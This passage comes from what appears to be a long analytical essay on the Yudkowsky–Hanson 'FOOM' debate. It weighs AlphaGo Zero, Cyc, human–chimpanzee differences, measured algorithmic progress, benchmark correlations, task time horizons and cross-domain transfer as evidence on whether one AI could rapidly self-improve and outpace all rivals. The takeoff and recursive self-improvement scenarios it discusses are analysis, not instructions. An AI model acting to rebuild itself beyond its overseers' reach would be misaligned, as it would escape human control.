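Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against the speed of its gains. His explanation was that reality was even further from Hanson's position than his own position was. An event can be surprising on both views without changing the likelihood ratio between them. If the chances had been 3 per cent and 2 per cent, the ratio would still be 1.5. But an event that is unlikely on both views may favour a third. Years later, one commenter argued that the success of neural networks mostly did not fit on a spectrum between the two men's positions and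 contradicted each of them in a different way.

It would have helped if Hanson and Yudkowsky had written down such probabilities before the event. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* searches about 700 pages of their debate for clear predictions and judges that Hanson probably did a little better overall. A reader of the review commented that if people still argue about whether a prediction came true, it may never have been a forecast.

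### The comparison with terrorist attacks

Hanson's best defence of his position is a comparison with terrorism. He agreed that a big attack is technically at least some evidence that attacks are becoming more frequent. But every day without an attack is then a little evidence that they are becoming rarer. Even if the rate never changes, a big attack will happen now and then, and the whole record may show no trend. Similarly, when researchers find a powerful new tool, that is weak evidence that such tools will matter more in future, but the days without such a discovery must be counted too.

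A Poisson model makes this exact. It describes events that arrive independently at a constant average rate. If the rate is r events a year, the probability of n events in t years is:

$$P(n) = \frac{(rt)^n e^{-rt}}{n!}$$

Suppose, again only for illustration, that researchers find 0.4 big tools a year on one view and 0.2 on the other.

| Big tools found | Period | Probability at 0.4 a year | Probability at 0.2 a year | Ratio |
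|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 26.8% | 16.4% | 1.64 |
| 1 | 5 years | 27.1% | 36.8% | 0.74 |
| 3 | 5 years | 18.0% | 6.1% | 2.94 |

Each discovery doubles the odds in favour of the higher rate, and each year multiplies them by 0.82 whether or not it contains a discovery. One discovery in one year therefore favours the higher rate by about 1.6 to 1, but a single discovery in five years counts slightly against it. The change comes at about three and a half years. Hanson is therefore right that one can't weigh AlphaGo Zero as evidence without deciding how long a period to count.

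The model treats all big tools as equal, but Yudkowsky was impressed by what this one could replace as well as by its existence. The model also does not account for whether tools are enough. Researchers could find them twice as fast as Hanson expected and still need years of complicated work to combine them.

### Replacing parts, and a run of successes

One commenter objected to treating AlphaGo Zero as just another tool. Earlier chess and Go programs had used many specific parts to capture the game's structure, and the new design did the work of some of those parts. If the main difficulty in software is managing complexity, as Hanson says, then a tool that removes complexity should matter more than one that must be fitted in beside the others.

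This is a good objection to the N+1 reply, but the commenter overstated it by writing that using the right central tool was the only thing that changed. DeepMind's ratings show that AlphaGo Master, which kept the handcrafted features, had already made most of the improvement over AlphaGo Lee. It is impressive that engineers could remove the special parts without weakening the program, but removing them wasn't the main source of its strength.

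Another commenter, who leaned towards Hanson, described what a real trend towards simplicity would look like. Researchers would adjust some part of a system by hand until a new idea let the system learn that part for itself. They would then try variations on the simpler design until another idea replaced those too, and so on at higher and higher levels. AlphaGo Zero could be one step in such a process, or an easy early use of a technology that had only just become practical. In the second case, neural-network software would later grow like other software, by adding subsystems and special cases.

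One participant replied that AlphaGo Zero was a third or fourth data point, because the same family of methods had recently transformed image recognition and learned to play Atari video games. In the Poisson example, three successes in five years favour the higher rate by almost 3 to 1, whereas a single success counted against it. But the 3 to 1 figure holds only if the successes were separate discoveries, and they may have been one unusually versatile discovery used three times, which would count as a single event. Hanson did not accept even that the new tool gave a bigger advantage on a wider range of tasks than earlier tools had.

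After OpenAI released GPT-3, a large language model, in 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo commented under Yudkowsky's essay that much the same could be said of it. GPT-3 used a simple, off-the-shelf design and a great deal of computing power, beat many specialised programs without extra training for each task, and improved on the previous version mainly by being bigger. The objection that a Go program is too narrow to count has less force against a system with so many uses. However, GPT-3 learned from human text, so it isn't evidence that AI can do without human knowledge. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* said that useful AI systems in general rely heavily on imitating human experts, and that game-playing programs have been the exception.

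### What would change their minds

Yudkowsky expected Hanson's side to answer that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn everything by playing itself. He thought this answer would have to assume that the real world contains many facts that are very hard to learn, even for an AI that gets through centuries of human-style learning in three days. It would also have to assume that people collected those facts over centuries of culture, and that AI can't absorb them quickly, although people absorb them from one another. He called this a "world-wrecking assumption", meaning that the world ends if it is false, and asked people to watch for evidence against it.

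An AI that quickly took in most of what people know would be such evidence. Yudkowsky did not name a result that would count against his own view, although by the same reasoning, repeated failure to build such an AI should. A commenter on Hanson's reply proposed a more specific test, which would count as evidence against a foom if researchers worked hard on neural networks that rewrite their own weights and design, and performance did not improve much.

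In his interview with AI Impacts, Hanson called AlphaGo a lump, meaning an unusually large single advance, but thought it no larger than others in seventy years of computing. He said the most obvious thing that would change his mind was a set of really big innovations that each greatly improved a system's performance. He also wanted better data on how large AI advances usually are. He had worked in AI and had noticed that researchers emphasized their systems' architecture in papers, while good systems seemed to be good because someone had put a lot of work into them. He suggested experiments that vary the architecture and the effort separately. A better architecture that improves performance by 10 per cent is worth having but won't put anyone far ahead, while one that improves it by a factor of 10 or 100 could suddenly put one team far ahead of the others.

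DeepMind had already run a small experiment of this kind when it trained four network designs on the same self-play games. Each of the two design changes added about 600 Elo points, which means odds of about 32 to 1 in a single game. Together they multiplied the odds of winning by about 1,000, far above Hanson's threshold. But the odds of winning exaggerate small differences in skill when one player is consistently better, and the experiment covered only one board game. Hanson would want to see a similar result in a system with many uses.

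He would also reconsider if scientists found a large difference in architecture between human brains and those of other primates. What he had read suggested that they have mostly the same parts in different proportions. But he warned that understanding most of the brain's volume might not explain how the brain works. Most programs spend most of their running time in a small fraction of their code. In a brain, where everything runs in parallel, the equivalent of that fraction would fill most of the volume. Scientists might find that 90 per cent of the brain follows one simple algorithm and still not understand how the brain works, because the rest could contain thousands of rarely used but essential parts.

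The two men's tests concern different things, so both could cite the same system as evidence. Suppose an AI absorbed most human knowledge within months, but only after thousands of engineers had made thousands of small improvements to it. Yudkowsky could say that the assumption he attributed to Hanson was wrong, while Hanson could say that no single innovation had made much difference, so no small team was likely to get far ahead by finding one.

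## Whether ability comes from design or from accumulated knowledge

A single innovation can put a small team far ahead only if a better design achieves a lot by itself. Days after the Jane Street debate in 2011, in a post that he and Yudkowsky reprinted, Hanson wrote that the key issue was how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are. For a foom to happen, he wrote, a research team would have to find such an insight and build an AI around it. The AI would then have to look for further insights more efficiently than all the other teams together and rebuild itself around each one. It might start out knowing almost nothing, yet become so good at learning that within weeks it would know more than the rest of the world combined.

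In this story the AI still needs a great deal of content, and the disagreement is about how hard that content is to acquire. If a good enough design can collect it in weeks, rivals get little protection from what they have already accumulated. But a better design helps only a little if most of the work lies in collecting the content and fitting it together.

Hanson expected future superintelligences to owe their abilities mostly to vast content and computing power, and only slightly to general improvements in architecture. Economists had found that most of the value of innovation comes from many small innovations, and that innovations with a wide scope are rare. Older AI researchers had told him that new architectures were almost always rearrangements of old ones. He also thought that most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power.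 As an example he gave Watson, the IBM program that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose success he credited to the integration of many small contributions.

Yudkowsky thought the mind looked like a few major systems working together, much as the body has one heart rather than many small ones. He pointed out that people who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others. Psychologists call the shared component of these abilities the g factor. Hanson answered that the correlation could have other causes. For example, if clever people marry people with different talents, their children inherit both, even if the talents are unrelated in the brain. Yudkowsky called the g factor fairly weak evidence. It is measured by comparing people who all have the same basic design, so it reveals little about what a different design would do.

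### Humans and chimpanzees

Both men used the comparison between humans and chimpanzees as evidence. The two species separated only a few million years ago, and Yudkowsky said they share 95 per cent of their genetic material, yet only humans run the world.

In *Surprised by Brains*, the Skeptic argues that this could never happen. If early humans are good at trading ideas, chimpanzees should be 95 per cent as good. Even if chimpanzees are worse at everything, the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage implies that they and humans can both gain from trade. The Believer replies that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will take more effort than anything the chimpanzee can give back is worth, but he can't say why such a small difference in brains should matter so much.

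In the post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky guessed that one improvement led to another. Apes that were better at modelling others became better at modelling themselves, which helped produce language. Language produced politics, which rewarded those who could outwit their rivals. He said it was hard to tell from fossils what had happened in what order. He knew that the human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, but thought that most of the difference between the two was almost certainly in the algorithms.

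This account supports a sudden foom less than it may seem to. Yudkowsky described "a whole bag of design improvements", so a programmer who found one of them would still lack the rest. His argument also depends on the claim that an AI, once started, could find the others much faster than evolution did.

Hanson explained the gap by culture. Chimpanzees have some culture, but in his view culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support. Humans had language, which made their culture more precise and easier to carry, and their free hands and wide ranges gave them more use for it. A simple model, which is not Hanson's, shows how this could work. Suppose a group invents n useful techniques in each generation and passes on a fraction f of all the techniques it has. The number of techniques, K, settles at the level where losses equal inventions:

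$$K = \frac{n}{1-f}$$

A group that invents ten techniques a generation and passes on half of what it knows ends up with 20 techniques. If it passes on 90 per cent, it ends up with 100, and if it passes on 99 per cent, it ends up with 1,000. Making copying a tenth more reliable, from 90 to 99 per cent, gives the group ten times as many techniques even though its inventors are no cleverer.

Hanson also argued that the chimpanzees gained nothing because they could not copy what humans had. Genes don't pass between species, so chimpanzees could not acquire the crucial changes in human brains, and they could not copy human culture well enough to benefit. Latecomers to farming and industry did not face that barrier. Yudkowsky answered that an unmodified human could not use an AI's improved "brainware" either. Hanson agreed that people might be unable to copy it but asked why other AIs would not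 copy it.

In a 2017 comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Peter McCluskey wrote that he had become substantially more confident in Hanson's position over the previous two years. He cited *The Secret of Our Success*, in which the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that social learning, or learning from others, was the key advantage that separated humans from other apes. By McCluskey's summary, three-year-old children score slightly worse than three-year-old chimpanzees on most parts of IQ-like tests and better only on social learning, while adult humans do better than chimpanzees in many categories but not all. McCluskey asked why an important improvement in general intelligence would be so hard to see at the age of three.

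One possible answer is that chimpanzees grow up faster, so a three-year-old chimpanzee is closer to its adult abilities than a child is. If humans have a better way of learning, its benefits would build up over a long childhood. The Believer in Yudkowsky's dialogue suggests something like this when he speaks of compound interest on learning. But testing adults can't settle the question, because they have had years of culture as well as years of growth. A clean test would need adults who had grown up without any culture. Still, the scores count against the idea that humans are better at every kind of thinking from the start.

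Culture also needs a brain that can take it in. Yudkowsky remarked in 2017 that humans learn from one another "using architecture". Hanson's position on this point was already close to his, since Hanson had written in 2011 that any gains in the architecture of the human brain must have been mainly gains in spreading innovations. So both could accept that a change in design made culture possible.

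Hanson and Yudkowsky still disagree about whether such a gain can happen again. In the model above, f can't exceed 1, and computers already copy files almost perfectly. If better copying was the whole human advantage, it was a one-time gain, as Hanson said, and a better design couldn't repeat it. Yudkowsky expects a better design to also raise n, the rate at which a mind discovers things on its own, and the comparison with chimpanzees sets no limit on n.

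### The dispute over Cyc

Cyc came closest to directly testing Hanson's view. Its programmers wrote each fact as a relation between named items, such as "Bob" linked to "engineer" by the relation "works as". An inference engine, a program that applies the rules of logic, then drew conclusions from millions of these entries. In 1993 Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha called content the bottleneck for AI.

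Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed testing any supposed AI by replacing all the English names in it with random symbols and seeing what it could still do. "Works as" might become "G17", and "engineer" might become "G92". Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion, would play just as well, because its play doesn't depend on what the pieces are called. Yudkowsky thought Cyc might still count and check some simple logic, but that the rest of its apparent knowledge existed only in the minds of people who read the labels.

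Hanson replied that the test was unfair, because a person couldn't hold a conversation either if every word they spoke or heard were replaced with a random symbol. Yudkowsky answered that a trainer could teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs for "Paris", "is capital of" and "France" in order, but could not explain to it that Paris is the capital of France, even though a chimpanzee's brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc. Hanson said that computers already did many things that no chimpanzee could learn. He thought answering encyclopedia questions might be the best weak ability to start from.

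Hanson made one testable prediction. He expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own formats if knowing a lot was anywhere near as important as Lenat thought.

Lenat expected Cyc to reach a point where it could read ordinary text and learn for itself. According to *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025), the project took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work to collect about 30 million assertions, but never reached that point. That is nearly $7 per assertion and about 15,000 assertions per person-year.

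Cyc had some practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that a company, Lucid, was using it to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. Lucid intended the program to show its chain of reasoning for each patient it chose. Shortly before Lenat died, he and Marcus (2023) proposed in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* combining this kind of traceable reasoning with language models, which produce plausible answers that may be wrong. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called Cyc "a magnificent experiment", although he had never managed to use it himself. Some researchers still want something like it, and Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that the goal of a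 comprehensive knowledge resource persists.

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* agrees. But Hanson's case for Cyc combined the claim that an AI needs an enormous amount of content before it can do much with the claim that people would have to enter that content by hand until the AI could read. Cyc's failure is evidence mainly against the second claim.

### What language models show

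A language model is a neural network that is first trained, in a stage called pretraining, to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of mostly human text. Training adjusts the network's weights so that, for example, "Paris" becomes likely after "the capital of France is", and it makes billions of such adjustments from text on nearly every subject. The network learns facts this way, without anyone entering them by hand.

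Language models also do better than Cyc on a version of Yudkowsky's test. Software turns each word into an arbitrary number before the network receives it. If someone consistently replaced every word in the training text with a random symbol, the network would learn the same patterns under different names. What it learns about "Paris" depends on how writers use the word, not on a label that a programmer understands. Hanson's objection also holds, because a model whose symbols were changed after training would fail on the new text, just as a person would fail to understand a language he had never heard.

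So a fairly simple, general design did what Lenat thought would first need decades of manual work. That supports Yudkowsky's claim that how a system learns matters more than what people have put into it. But the design achieves very little without text to learn from, and most of a language model's knowledge was accumulated and written down by people over centuries.

The amount of computing used also counts against Yudkowsky's 2008 position. He guessed that a desktop computer of the day, or even one from 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's. Developers instead got their results from ever larger training runs on specialised chips. They may not have found the design he had in mind, however. Language models show that a simple design can be enough with huge resources, but not that those resources are necessary. A person learns to speak from far less language than a model reads,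 so another way of learning may need much less content and computing.

### Algorithms, data and computing power

Researchers have tried to measure how much of the progress comes from each source, usually by counting the arithmetic operations a training run needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new method reaches that level with a tenth of the operations, its compute-equivalent gain is 10.

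An earlier study had estimated that algorithms for language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The computing power used in training grew about ten-million-fold in roughly a decade. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally, computing power therefore contributed about 60 per cent of the combined growth and algorithms about 40 per cent.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the individual improvements behind the 22,000 figure. They took a small Transformer, the type of network in nearly all current language models, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much computing the network needed to reach the same loss. Most of the replacements changed the computing needed by less than a factor of 2.

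Gundlach and colleagues also compared the Transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory), an older type of network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. A Transformer can compare each word directly with all the earlier ones. With the other tested improvements included, the modern network was 7.9 times more efficient than the LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Published estimates for better data and other changes they did not test would raise the total to about 76, which still leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

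Their explanation was that some improvements are worth more in larger training runs. They trained both types of network at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million weights for the Transformers, and found that the Transformer's loss fell faster as computing power increased. The loss of each type roughly follows a power law:

$$L = L_0 + aC^{-\alpha}$$

C is the computing power, L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes, and α is how quickly the rest falls. If a newer design has a larger exponent, β, then setting the two losses equal gives its compute-equivalent gain:

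$$f(C) = k\,C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

Here k is a constant. If α is, for example, 80 per cent of β, the gain grows with the fifth root of the computing power. A new design that is 10 times more efficient in a small experiment will then be about 160 times more efficient in a run a million times larger, even though nobody has improved the design in between.

When Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured curves to the computing budget that the trend among notable models had reached by 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold total gain. The change from LSTMs to early Transformers contributed a factor of 352. A better balance between network size and the amount of text contributed another factor of 3.7. Early advice was to spend most additional computing power on larger networks, but later research found that developers should increase network size and text equally. All the other improvements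 together contributed a factor of 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the two largest changes made up 88 per cent of the total.

This partly supports Yudkowsky, because one change of architecture produced most of the gain, whereas Hanson would have expected hundreds of small changes. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer's advantage was a factor of about 77 at the computing budgets of 2017, the year it appeared. Hanson had told AI Impacts that an architecture better by a factor of 10 or 100 could put one team far ahead.

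But a 77-fold difference in computing power does not imply a 77-fold difference in ability. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured, 77 times as much computing power lowers the reducible part of the loss by only about a third. The second-largest change also has as much to do with content as with design, since it consisted of using more text.

A small team would have benefited least. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the scale of the smallest experiments, algorithmic progress over the whole period might have been only about twentyfold, less than the improvement in hardware over ten years. They add that researchers may overlook an important new architecture because it looks unremarkable in small tests, or even worse than the old one. These results suggest that a basement project of the kind Yudkowsky imagined could find a much better design without recognizing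 it.

The estimates depend on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) points out that the largest experiments were about five orders of magnitude smaller than the furthest scale to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated, and the LSTM runs were at least six orders smaller. Over that distance, a small error in an exponent becomes a large error in the result. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that better tuning could have helped the LSTMs, which few researchers have tried to scale up. Tuning had already changed researchers' view of SGD, a training method they long thought unsuitable for Transformers until someone found settings that made it almost as good as its rival.

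Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, thinks data explains much of the remaining improvement. Its essay compares GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, the newer model would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. Over the same period, developers moved from training on raw web pages to training on carefully filtered text and text written by other models for that use. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

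Epoch AI also gives the example of distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the computing power, not counting what was used to train the larger model. Distillation passes on what an earlier model has learned, so it is closer to Hanson's idea of content than to an improvement in architecture, although it appears in the statistics as more efficient software.

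*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of the yearly gain at roughly 3 to 4 times, but other estimates are much lower or higher. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds the data and model size fixed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that the computing needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least computing any developer had yet used to reach a given score, and its figure includes post-training, the further training that follows pretraining.

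| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Algorithms, with data and model size fixed | about 1.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Identified improvements at the growing budgets of 2012–2023 | about 2.1× |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Computing needed to match GPT-2's loss | about 2.5× |
| Epoch AI | Computing needed for the same capability, including post-training | about 10× (2× to 50×) |
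| MIRI | Lowest computing yet used to reach a capability score | 16× to 60× |

The figures rise as the measures include more factors beyond the network's design. That is what one would expect if better data and training examples accounted for much of the gain, but the methods and periods also differ, so the gaps between the rows don't measure what data contributes. Epoch AI describes its figure as a best guess that might change from day to day.

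The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger modern Transformers with one further improvement, worth a constant factor of 2. These models become about 63 per cent more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but don't improve at all after the first step when compared with ordinary Transformers. Someone could therefore cite the same models as evidence of rapid progress in design or of growth in computing power alone.

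### What "special sauce" could mean

Yudkowsky's phrase leaves open what humans have that AlphaGo Zero lacks, and the comparison with chimpanzees allows at least three answers.

It could be a learning rule, a general way of turning experience into skill that works in almost any field. This meaning suits Yudkowsky best, because a small team could in principle discover such a rule, and an AI that had it could gather its own content. The children's test scores count against this reading, though they don't exclude a rule whose benefits take years to appear. Language models may already have the rule, in which case it needs far more text than a child does. Otherwise it is still undiscovered, and nobody can say how much computing power it will need.

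If the special sauce is a capacity for culture, humans are special because they can learn what others know and pass it on with little loss. Hanson's account of human evolution fits this meaning. A machine with this capacity would make one large gain when it absorbed existing knowledge. Its later gains would depend on how fast humans or machines added to that knowledge.

Generality could instead come from scale, appearing once a brain or a network passes some threshold of size. Humans would then have much the same design as chimpanzees, in a brain about four times as large. The smooth curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted show no such threshold in the loss itself, but a small further fall in loss might still let a network do a task it had failed at before. If there is a threshold, whoever could afford the largest training run would probably cross it first, and rivals could follow by spending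 as much.

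## Whether AI improves one domain at a time

"Domain-specific" can mean three things. It can mean that a finished program does only one task, as a chess computer does. It can mean that engineers must rebuild a method for each task, starting again for bridge after making a chess program. Or it can mean that progress in one field doesn't carry over to others.

The finished AlphaGo Zero plays only Go, but its method was general enough for DeepMind to reuse it for chess and shogi in AlphaZero. AlphaZero trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights, so only the researchers' work carried over between games, not any learned skill.

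A laboratory with a broad method can enter a new field quickly if its system can practise there, as AlphaZero could. A foom would be helped much more by skill that carries over between fields, because the system would then need less practice in each new field and might become good at work for which no practice games exist.

### A toolbox or a single ability

Commenters on Hanson's 2017 reply disagreed about whether skills in different fields would arrive together. One pointed out that people can do theoretical physics, chemistry and computer science even though evolution never selected for them, so these abilities must have come with others that it did select for. The commenter therefore thought that researchers who could build an AI as good as a human chemist could probably build one as good as a human mechanical engineer at about the same time. The commenter expected all the abilities to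 come at once, perhaps with few useful products before then.

The commenter who had compared AI to a toolbox replied that nobody believes in a separate brain module for chemistry, and that a mind could be general because its tools together covered most problems, even if no single tool did everything. Another participant added that a program could choose the right narrow program for each task, as a person switches between applications on a computer.

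Both accounts explain how people can do physics without having evolved for it. But a better tool helps only in the fields that use it, while an improvement in a single underlying ability helps in every field. The prediction that there would be few useful products along the way has held up badly, because people found language models useful for writing and programming while the models were still much worse than experts at both.

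### Scores that rise together

If one ability underlies many skills, a model that does well on one test should usually do well on others. Epoch AI checked this on 17 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. It used rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs of different kinds.

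Factor analysis is a way to find a small number of hidden quantities that could account for all the scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and found that a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in scores.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that psychologists use the term "general intelligence" for correlations between abilities, not for the number of abilities, so it may be the wrong name for this factor. The correlations can also arise without a single underlying ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds in which the scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, developers can only improve one underlying ability, and everything else improves with it. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes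 separate work, but customers want all of them, so developers improve them all.

A simple model, which is not Epoch AI's, shows how the contingent world can produce high correlations. Suppose each model's score on a test is the sum of a general trend, T, which rises with the model's release date, and a deviation, e, that is unrelated from one test to the next. The correlation between any two tests is then

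$$r = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

where the two σ's are the spreads of the trend and of the deviations. If the models come from several years, the trend might spread their scores twice as much as the deviations do, and r is 4/5, or 0.8. If they all appeared within a few months, the trend might spread them only half as much as the deviations do, and r falls to 0.2. Nothing in the model says whether work on one test helps with another.

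Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tried to remove the effect of release date. He used 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard and the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 (one model run at two levels of effort counts as two configurations). The main factor accounted for 74.5 per cent of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and it closely followed release date. After Zhu adjusted every score for release date, the share fell to 59.6 per cent. The size of the fall is very uncertain, and the data are consistent with no fall. The adjustment also removes real progress, since newer models are better partly because of general improvements.

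Four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate paid work, such as professional assignments and customer service. They did not form a separate factor, so skill at office work was not clearly distinct from skill at exams. An average of the other 11 scores predicted 77 per cent of the variation on a held-out work benchmark, and using three factors instead raised this to 81 per cent. That improvement reversed with statistical methods that fitted the data less well.

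Epoch AI also found a weaker second dimension in its data. Models at one end were good at tasks with many steps, such as operating a computer, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models at that end were all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, which had concentrated on programming agents. So a developer's priorities affect which skills its models have. Epoch AI took this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on agents had not made Claude exceptional at mathematics.

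### How long a task AI can finish

Models can rise on every test at once and still be years further ahead in some fields than in others. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the gaps with a "time horizon", which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. It counts length in the time a human professional needs. If a task takes a person t minutes and the model's horizon is h minutes, METR estimates the chance of success as

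$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

The slope β was about 0.6 on METR's own tasks. A model with a horizon of one hour would therefore complete 65 per cent of half-hour tasks, 50 per cent of one-hour tasks and 35 per cent of two-hour tasks. METR adds a term for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. The best models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, competition mathematics and science questions. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when they operated a computer through its screen or a web browser. One possible reason is inaccurate mouse clicks, which caused 75 per cent of the failures in one computer-use benchmark.

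Horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as those for software, so METR described computer use as about two years behind. That is consistent with a fiftyfold gap, which is between five and six doublings of about four months each. Tesla's self-driving system improved more slowly, doubling about every 20 months, though METR had to measure it differently. None of the fields had clearly stopped improving.

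The horizons are now out of date, but METR still expects such gaps. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, horizons probably range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. The gaps can also favour AI. Epoch AI notes that models can quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read.

In August 2026, researchers posted on LessWrong a statistical model that places AI systems and groups of people on the same scales. It ranked the best AI systems above every human group on science questions, including committees of experts, though the researchers thought this reflected the systems' recall more than their ability to do science. On long practical tasks, the systems were only about level with a skilled generalist. On abstract visual puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but not experts. These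 rankings are rough, since the researchers had scores for only 6 per cent of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and four of their ten runs placed the human groups differently.

### Whether practice in mathematics helps elsewhere

Experiments can show better than correlations whether AI improves in several fields at once because the gains share an underlying cause, or only because developers work on all of those fields. A researcher trains a model in one field and tests it in others, so the developer's other work can't explain the result.

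Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a Chinese language model that had gone through only pretraining, on mathematics problems alone. They trained one copy to imitate worked solutions written by a larger model. A second copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for correct final answers. The scores are percentages:

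| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

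Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved every other skill in the table, with large gains in science and programming. Imitation improved mathematics almost as much but damaged programming and the ability to follow instructions. Part of the improvement may have little to do with reasoning. A model fresh from pretraining often doesn't answer questions in an orderly way, and any training on questions and answers might teach it to.

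Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the reinforcement learning with 48,000 mathematics problems on the same Qwen model and on Google's Gemma-3-12B. Both models got better at mathematics, but on many tests in other fields one improved and the other got worse. Google had already trained its model to follow instructions, which may partly explain the difference.

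Cheng and colleagues explain such results by supposing that a model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning makes it more likely to choose the strategies that worked on the training problems. In an idealised version of their theory, the model drops all the other strategies and keeps the successful ones in their old proportions. If S is the set of strategies that training favours and M is the set that works on a new task, the chance of choosing one that works becomes

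$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(M) = \frac{\pi_0(S \cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

where π₀ is the probability before training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model tries exhaustive search 50 per cent of the time, algebra 30 per cent and repeated halving 20 per cent, and that training favours the last two. The model now chooses algebra 60 per cent of the time. On a new task that only algebra can solve, its chance of choosing the right strategy doubles, but on one that needs exhaustive search, the chance falls from 50 per cent to zero. The same training can therefore help in one field and do harm in another.

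In this theory, training changes only the model's preferences and gives it no new strategies. To see how real models behave, Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from the Qwen model before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7 per cent of the later answers used a strategy that had not appeared among the earlier answers to the same question. The model may have learned those strategies in training, or it may already have been able to use them but done so too rarely for them to show up in 16 attempts.

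The amount of pretraining text on a field may matter too. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) compared six domains. Performance in mathematics, programming and science clearly improved with training in other domains. Performance on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, which are less common in pretraining text, improved mainly with training in the same domain. If the difference in pretraining text is the cause, reinforcement learning is largely bringing out skills that the model had partly learned from human writing, and it should help less in fields that people seldom write about.

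Training on games can transfer as well. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), models trained only on games improved by 21.8 per cent in algebra, even though they had not become good at the games. These experiments show that skills can carry over between domains, but the effects were uneven and sometimes negative, which doesn't support the idea of a single ability. The experiments also cover only tasks that a computer can mark automatically, and none tested whether practising mathematics makes a model better at a job such as managing a warehouse.

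### The Goodhart Singularity

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed argues that an AI that takes over AI research will not soon become superhuman at everything else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed argues that a laboratory cut off from the world could only improve its AI against its own tests, so the AI's scores would rise faster than its ability outside the laboratory.

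Reed claims that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise. He argues that learning more from each example won't help where no examples exist. Simulations won't help either, partly because AI researchers can't judge success at a task they don't yet understand. He concludes that in most fields the data will come only from using AI in the real economy, which is slow and expensive.

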